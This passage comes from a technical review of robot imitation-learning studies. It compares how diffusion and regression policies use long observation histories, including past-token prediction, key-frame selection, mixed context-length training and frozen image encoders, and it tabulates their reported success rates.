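On three simulated tasks, regression policies with long histories had ratios above 1, as the copycat account predicts. Diffusion policies had the opposite problem, with ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1. Torne and colleagues describe this as a failure to use past actions but did not establish its cause. One possible cause is that a diffusion policy draws at random from several plausible continuations. Unless it uses the history to stay with one, it may start round the left of an obstacle in one chunk and round the right in the next.

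However, the ratio describes the actions a policy produces, not what information it uses from its history. A policy that fumbles or jitters will have a low ratio for that reason alone. A lower ratio is also not always worse, since Wen and colleagues' adversary made actions less predictable and raised returns.

### Making the policy reconstruct its past

The remedy that Torne and colleagues propose, past-token prediction, makes the policy output the actions it has already taken along with those to come:

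$$\hat a_{t-k:t+h} = \pi(o_{t-k:t}).$$

A token here is one action in the sequence. The input contains observations but no past actions, so the policy has to infer from the observations what it did. Wen and colleagues instead used an adversary to train the encoder to hide the previous action. The two remedies are compatible because inferring past actions is for policies that depend on them too little, while hiding the previous action is for policies that depend on them too much.

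The standard tasks in the table are four existing simulated benchmarks. The other two tasks require memory. In one, a robot moves a block to the centre and then back to where it started. In the other, it puts a square part on a peg and removes it twice before leaving it there. The numbers are success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. Policies with history received 16 steps, and those in the "short" rows received two.

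| Policy | Four standard tasks, average | Returning a block | Repeated placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, short | 64 | 28 | 12 |
| Diffusion, history | 19 | 20 | 3 |
| Diffusion, history and past-token prediction | 73 | 98 | 93 |
| Regression, short | 36 | 43 | 0 |
| Regression, history | 50 | 100 | 89 |
| Regression, history and past-token prediction | 55 | 99 | 90 |

Past-token prediction turned the worst diffusion policy into the best. It made little difference to the regression policies, which handled both memory tasks with plain history even though they were the group with copycat-like ratios. The collapse in the second row therefore cannot be a general effect of long histories, and something about the diffusion policy, its network or its training must contribute.

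On four tasks with real robots, the policies with past-token prediction succeeded 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 15 per cent for those with a short history. Policies with plain history had close to zero success on three of the four tasks. When they failed, policies with a short history replaced the wrong object or miscounted scoops, while those with plain history missed grasps and put objects down in the wrong place.

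Past-token prediction also lets the policy check its candidate actions while the robot is running. The policy generates several candidate sequences, compares the past actions in each with those it took, and carries out the sequence that matches best. Torne and colleagues gained about 5 per cent this way on three difficult tasks. In a later test by another group, the check added one success in 200 trials on one task and two on another, which is no more than chance would produce.

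### Progress that the policy loses track of

Plain history did less damage in Mark and colleagues' simulations, and they traced this partly to longer action chunks. In one task, a robot types the password 1112134 on buttons whose positions change between episodes. After a 1, the next digit may be 1, 2 or 3, so the policy has to track how many buttons it has pressed. Mark and colleagues trained a probe to predict this number from the policy's internal features, then applied it to both expert runs and the policy's own runs.

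On expert runs, the probe was accurate whether the policy predicted 10 actions at a time or 50. On the policy's own runs, the probe's error was 7.2 times as large as on expert runs with chunks of 10, and 2.9 times as large with chunks of 50. Many features that indicated progress in the demonstrations no longer did so when the policy's own behaviour shaped the history. This is direct evidence of history shift inside the encoder, which a success rate alone can't provide.

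Longer chunks probably help because copying the previous action predicts them poorly. The driver who repeats 95 per cent of actions from one step to the next keeps the same action for ten further steps only 60 per cent of the time, and for 50 steps 8 per cent. To predict the whole chunk, a policy has to learn what makes the driver change action. In support of this explanation, a policy that learned to predict 50 actions but carried out only 10 before taking a new observation still did much better than one that learned to predict 10.

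To help the encoder, Mark and colleagues then trained it to also predict the true number of buttons pressed. Its accuracy rose on unseen expert runs but fell from 86 to 18 per cent on the policy's own runs, close to the 14 per cent expected from guessing among seven values. The success rate, which for this task is the share of buttons pressed in the right order, fell from 55.5 to 19.0 per cent.

The extra task rewards any feature that predicts progress in the demonstrations, including features that work only there. The rhythm of the demonstrators' presses might be one, but nobody identified which features the encoder used. Mark and colleagues conclude that the main limit is how well the demonstrations cover the possible histories. The experiment supports this only indirectly. Adding a correct label to the training task did not fix the policy, but the demonstrations stayed the same, so the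 experiment did not test whether more varied histories would have helped.

Extra tasks about the past can also help. Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*, trained a policy to answer questions about earlier events, such as where an object was, and success rose by 7 percentage points. Separately, letting the policy retrieve only the most relevant stored steps added 9 points. The questions covered many kinds of event, so a single shortcut would have helped less than it does with counting button presses. That may explain the different result, but the tasks and networks also differed.

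### Keeping only the key frames

If the demonstrations cover too few histories, one can collect more demonstrations or, as Mark and colleagues did, make the histories more alike. Suppose a robot has to add two spoonfuls of sugar and may miss up to three times before each. That gives $4 \times 4 = 16$ patterns of misses, and a demonstrator who never misses covers only one. If the policy receives only the images in which sugar dropped into the cup, its input is nearly the same for all 16 patterns.

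Their method uses a vision-language model, a large pretrained network that answers questions about images. Once a second, it answers a yes-or-no question written for the task, such as whether the robot has just dropped marshmallows into the bowl. With $\phi(o_t) = 1$ for "yes", the key frames are the moments when the answer changes from no to yes:

$$\mathcal{K} = \{t : \phi(o_t) = 1 \text{ and } \phi(o_{t-1}) = 0\}.$$

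The policy receives these images and the current one. An answer takes three to five seconds to arrive, so training hides any key frame from the last three seconds to prepare the policy for the delay.

The success rates on a real two-armed robot, in per cent, were as follows. The puzzle scores include partial credit because complete solutions were rare.

| Task | Key frames | Past-token prediction | Plain history | Current image |
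|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding keys in six drawers | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Moving two handfuls of marshmallows | 65.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Swapping mugs in a coffee machine | 60.0 | 40.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Unstacking and restacking a puzzle | 56.0 | 52.0 | 21.0 | 6.5 |
| Average | 53.6 | 31.8 | 12.8 | 14.4 |

Key frames did best on every task, though the margins are uncertain. The 33.3 per cent in the drawer search, for example, is 6 successes in 18 trials. Past-token prediction helped a lot with the mugs and the puzzle, but little with the marshmallows and not at all with the drawers. Mark and colleagues attribute this pattern to what can be inferred from past actions. An arm pulls away from a drawer in the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed, so the policy can't distinguish the two cases by reconstructing the movement.

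The policy now depends on the detector. If the detector misses the first handful of marshmallows, the policy's input looks as though no handful has gone in, so the robot will probably add one too many. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) supports this reasoning. Its policy receives the past as video, and masking one completed pick-and-place event lowered the policy's count by exactly one. False key frames cause the opposite mistake. In Mark and colleagues' trials, the detector sometimes mistook an empty-handed drop for a successful one, and the robot pressed the "finished" button too early. Late key frames also lowered success somewhat in the mug task, where the robot has to decide soon after a grasp. Replacing the detected key frames with an image certain to contain the necessary information raised success from 60 to 70 per cent.

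*Workspace Models* later tested a similar key-frame method on four other tasks, where it averaged 66.8 per cent. A learned summary, trained to reconstruct the parts of past images that a vision-language model had marked as relevant, averaged 91.5 per cent. In two of the three simulated tasks, every failure with key frames was a control error, such as when the policy remembered which drawer to open but narrowly missed the handle.

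Policies trained with moderately early or late key frames did better than policies trained with perfectly timed ones, but very irregular timing also hurt performance. When key frames always appear at exactly the right moment, the policy trains on a narrow range of histories and can overfit to them.

### About two hundred policies

Neither study had varied the amount of data, the network and the context length together. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied all three in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, training about 200 policies across five simulated tasks, three dataset sizes per task and three kinds of network. Three of the tasks need little history: lifting a cube, putting a square part on a peg, and pushing a T-shaped block to a target. In the other two, the robot moves a block from one of two sides to the centre and then back to the same side,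 pushing it in one task and grasping it in the other.

For each task, they trained policies with a typical number of demonstrations, such as 160 for the T-shaped block and 24 for grasping and returning, and with half and double that number. For lifting, a longer history did no harm with any amount of data. For the peg and the T-shaped block, it lowered success when data were scarce, and the drop shrank as data increased. Pushing a block and returning it requires memory, yet policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones when trained on 24 demonstrations, and did better with 48 or 96. The grasping version already worked with 12 demonstrations.

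Agarwal and colleagues found that the disadvantage of longer histories depends on the amount of data and can nearly disappear. This qualifies the common view that longer histories hurt policies on tasks that don't need memory. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) cites several studies in which policies with little or no history generally did better on such tasks.

The type of network also mattered. The usual design joins all past observations into one long vector, which adjusts the layers that remove noise from the actions. At 80 steps, this network has 235 million parameters. Cross-attention keeps the observations separate by time step and learns which ones to use, so the network stays at about 151 million parameters. The two designs did about equally well with short histories, but cross-attention did better with long histories and little data. More data narrowed the gap, and giving both designs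 the same number of parameters did not change the result in the tests with little data.

The third design was a larger version of the diffusion transformer that Torne and colleagues had used, with some settings changed in its favour. It did poorly in many cases, and more data didn't help much. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that using this network made long histories look worse in 2025 than they are.

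### Failures of memory and failures of the hand

Agarwal and colleagues scored the two return tasks in two parts to find out what goes wrong with long histories. Manipulation completion is the share of runs in which the robot brings the block to the centre and back to either side. Contextual success is the share of those runs in which it chooses the correct side. Suppose the robot brings the block back in 60 of 100 runs, and to the correct side in 57 of them. Manipulation completion is then 60 per cent, contextual success 95 per cent and overall success 57 per cent.

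With long histories, contextual success was always high, even where overall success was low. The policies that failed did so mostly because they didn't move the block properly. This agrees with what Torne and colleagues saw on real robots, where plain history led to bad grasps instead of wrong decisions. These movement errors also help explain why grasping needed fewer demonstrations than pushing. Policies with long histories gripped the block 1.2 to 1.4 cm off centre on average and still succeeded, whereas a push that is slightly off sends the block in the wrong direction.

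The two scores don't completely separate memory from manipulation. Contextual success covers only the runs in which the robot finished moving the block, and those runs probably stayed closest to the demonstrations, where memory is most likely to work. Mark and colleagues, whose probe also covered runs that went wrong, found that policies did lose track of their progress.

A lack of memory can also look like clumsiness. In the grasping task, four steps of history often didn't show whether the policy was on its way to the centre or back. Policies limited to that history therefore switched between the two, moved jerkily and ended up in positions where they could no longer grasp properly.

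On the peg task with little data, giving the one-vector network a longer history lowered its error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered its success rate. *WorldToken* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this on 23 kitchen tasks with 300 demonstrations each. As the context grew from one step to ten, the held-out error fell steadily from 0.149 to 0.132, while the success rate rose from 47 per cent to 51 per cent at five steps and then fell to 48 per cent. Choosing the context length by held-out error would have meant using ten steps, although five gave the highest success rate.

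### Training on mixed context lengths

Policies given short histories avoid much of this overfitting, so Agarwal and colleagues trained a single policy on both short and long histories. At each training step, the algorithm samples a length $m$ and gives the policy only the last $m$ observations. The policy learns to act well from a few recent observations and to use older ones where they help.

They tried two ways of drawing $m$. The first uses the maximum length 80 per cent of the time and a random shorter length otherwise. The second starts with the shortest history, adds longer ones during the first half of training and then switches to the first scheme. The second scheme, combined with predicting only a few past actions, worked better when data were scarce. When there was enough data for plain history to work, the first scheme did better, combined with predicting all past actions.

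With half the usual data, mixing history lengths raised success to between 1.25 and 2 times that of the best plain long-history policy, depending on the task. The long-history policies then matched the best short-history ones. With the usual amount of data, the better of the two schemes did not reduce success.

Each of these results comes from a single training run. Agarwal and colleagues saved up to 13 versions of each policy during training, tested each version in 200 trials and reported the best score. If all 13 versions had a true success rate of 50 per cent, the best would score about 56 per cent by chance. Reporting the best version inflates every policy's score in roughly the same way, so it is unlikely to explain a doubling, but some of the smaller differences may not be real.

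WorldToken also trains on every history length up to its maximum, because the policy predicts an action chunk after each observation in a training window. Yet policies trained with up to ten steps succeeded only 28 per cent of the time when they received one step at test time, compared with 47 per cent for policies trained on single observations. Training on mixed lengths therefore does not guarantee that a policy works well at each length. The share of training that each length gets may matter.

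That result also affects how to read WorldToken's memory test, in which a robot sorts three blocks by swapping them in a fixed order. The policy succeeded in 95 per cent of episodes with 608 steps of history, about 146 seconds, but in only 28 per cent when the same policy received just the last 32 steps. The drop proves that the policy used its long history, but it probably overstates the benefit of a long history, since a policy trained with 32 steps might have done better than 28 per cent.

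### Freezing the image encoder

Long histories of images make training slow. Torne and colleagues avoided this by training the image encoder with short histories, freezing its weights and storing its output for every recorded image. They then used long histories to train only the part of the policy that combines these outputs. Training took a fifth of the usual time, and they saw no loss of performance. The other two studies tested the effect of freezing the encoder and reached opposite conclusions.

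| Study | Source of the frozen encoder | Task | Past-token prediction | Effect of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torne and colleagues | Policy with two images | Several simulated tasks | Yes | Faster training, no loss seen |
| Mark and colleagues | Policy with one image | Password | No | Success fell from 55.5 to 43.5 per cent |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Policy with a short history | T-shaped block, peg | Yes | Success rose |
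| Agarwal and colleagues | Policy with a short history | Pushing a block and returning it | Yes | No similar benefit |

The tasks require different information from old images. To keep track of the password, the policy must be able to tell from an old image which button the robot was touching. An encoder trained only to choose the next movement from the current image is less likely to preserve that detail. For the T-shaped block, the policy needs the positions of the block and the robot from both old and current images, so the frozen encoder already provides them.

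Another difference is that Mark and colleagues froze the encoder of a policy trained without past-token prediction. Agarwal and colleagues found that past-token prediction had no clear benefit by itself and that it and freezing seemed to work best together. The amount of data may also matter. A frozen encoder can't overfit to long histories while the policy trains, and this helps more with the 50 to 160 demonstrations that Agarwal and colleagues used for the peg and the T-shaped block than with the 600 for the password. But data can't be the whole explanation, because pushing and returning had only 24 or 48 demonstrations and freezing brought no similar benefit.

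None of the studies varied these factors one at a time. Freezing the encoder is a reasonable way to save computation when the policy needs the same kind of information from old images as from the current one. If the task depends on a detail that matters only later, the encoder should keep training.

### Coverage, data and architecture

The three explanations overlap. More demonstrations usually cover more kinds of history. Key frames have a similar effect because they leave fewer histories to cover. The network and the training task determine how well the policy acts on histories that the demonstrations still don't cover.

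If this is right, differences between methods should shrink as data increase, and in several cases they did. Mark and colleagues trained policies on up to 900 demonstrations of the mug task. Adding data at first made the plain-history policy worse, perhaps because the new demonstrations used more varied strategies, but it eventually matched the key-frame policy. The gap between cross-attention and the one-vector design also closed with more data.

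But coverage cannot be the only factor. Torne and colleagues trained diffusion and regression policies on the same demonstrations with the same 16 steps of history. On repeated placement, the diffusion policies succeeded 3 per cent of the time and the regression policies 89 per cent. Adding past-token prediction to the diffusion policies raised their success to 93 per cent with no new data.

The number of demonstrations isn't the only factor either. In the toy task from *Workspace Models*, where an agent must remember a target it saw once, policies with the full history did worse as episodes grew longer, and beyond some point more demonstrations seemed to stop helping. Park and Levine's robot arm is stronger evidence because it had an endless supply of fresh demonstrations. Extra demonstrations improve coverage only if they contain histories like those the policy will produce. *MEM* (2026)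 reports good results from a large policy with memory and no extra training task of this kind, and suggests that the scale and diversity of its data may be the reason.

The marshmallow task comes closest to a direct comparison of the studies. Mark and colleagues had 250 demonstrations, some of which included failed grasps and retries, and their policy with plain history succeeded 25 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations on their own version of the task and reported high success with plain history in 20 trials per network. All three of their networks did about equally well, so cross-attention cannot explain the difference between the studies' results. The policies of Agarwal and colleagues received 92 consecutive observations, while those of Mark and colleagues received four past images, three seconds apart. The robots and control settings also differed,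 and any of these differences could be responsible.

Training two policies on equal numbers of demonstrations, one set smooth and the other full of deliberate mistakes and recoveries, could separate the effect of coverage from that of quantity, but none of the three studies did this. Architecture is easier to isolate, and there is good evidence that it matters. *Scaling Short-Term Memory of Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shah, Jenamani and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy with a learned gate that can suppress what attention retrieves from the past. The policy's success rate on household memory tasks rose from 16 to 42 per cent as the history grew from 1 to 512 steps, without any extra training task.

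A policy can also discard a history that has stopped being useful. *MOON* leaves a trained navigation policy unchanged and clears its stored images only when an alarm indicates that the robot has left its route. This requires no new demonstrations, but it suits navigation better than a task like counting marshmallows, where clearing the memory would lose the count.

### The dynamics stayed the same

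In all three studies, each policy ran on the robot and task it had trained for, usually from new starting positions. The unfamiliar histories came from the policy's own mistakes, so the results concern history shift. They do not show whether a long history would help or hurt if the objects became heavier or the motors weaker.

One task in *Workspace Models* comes closer. A robot has two attempts to lift a bar and keep it level, without knowing where the bar's centre of mass is. In the demonstrations, the robot first lifts the bar by the middle, which reveals the centre of mass, and then grips it at that point. When policies received the current and previous images, 88 per cent of their failures were due to memory. When they received a longer history, all the remaining failures were due to control. A history can therefore carry information about physical properties, at least when the demonstrations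 show how to obtain and use it.

*Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) deals with a similar case, in which a robot detects that an object's mass is off-centre while lifting it and needs to remember this for a later grasp. The robot stores an estimate of the object's physical properties and corrects it whenever the object moves differently than predicted. A short observation window would lose this information after the robot puts the object down.

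Key frames in their present form might also lose information about mass, because one image of a moving object can't show whether it weighs 20 or 40 kg. Mark and colleagues suggest storing short image sequences for events such as a failed grasp, which would also suit this case.

Past-token prediction has a different weakness. With the free 20 kg mass, a policy can reconstruct each past force as 20 times the acceleration. If the mass is actually 40 kg, a push of 10 newtons produces an acceleration of 0.25 m/s², which the policy still multiplies by 20 to get 5 newtons. The controller has a record of the force it applied, so it could detect the change by comparing that force with the reconstructed one. Torne and colleagues make the same comparison in their check, but use it only to choose between candidate actions.
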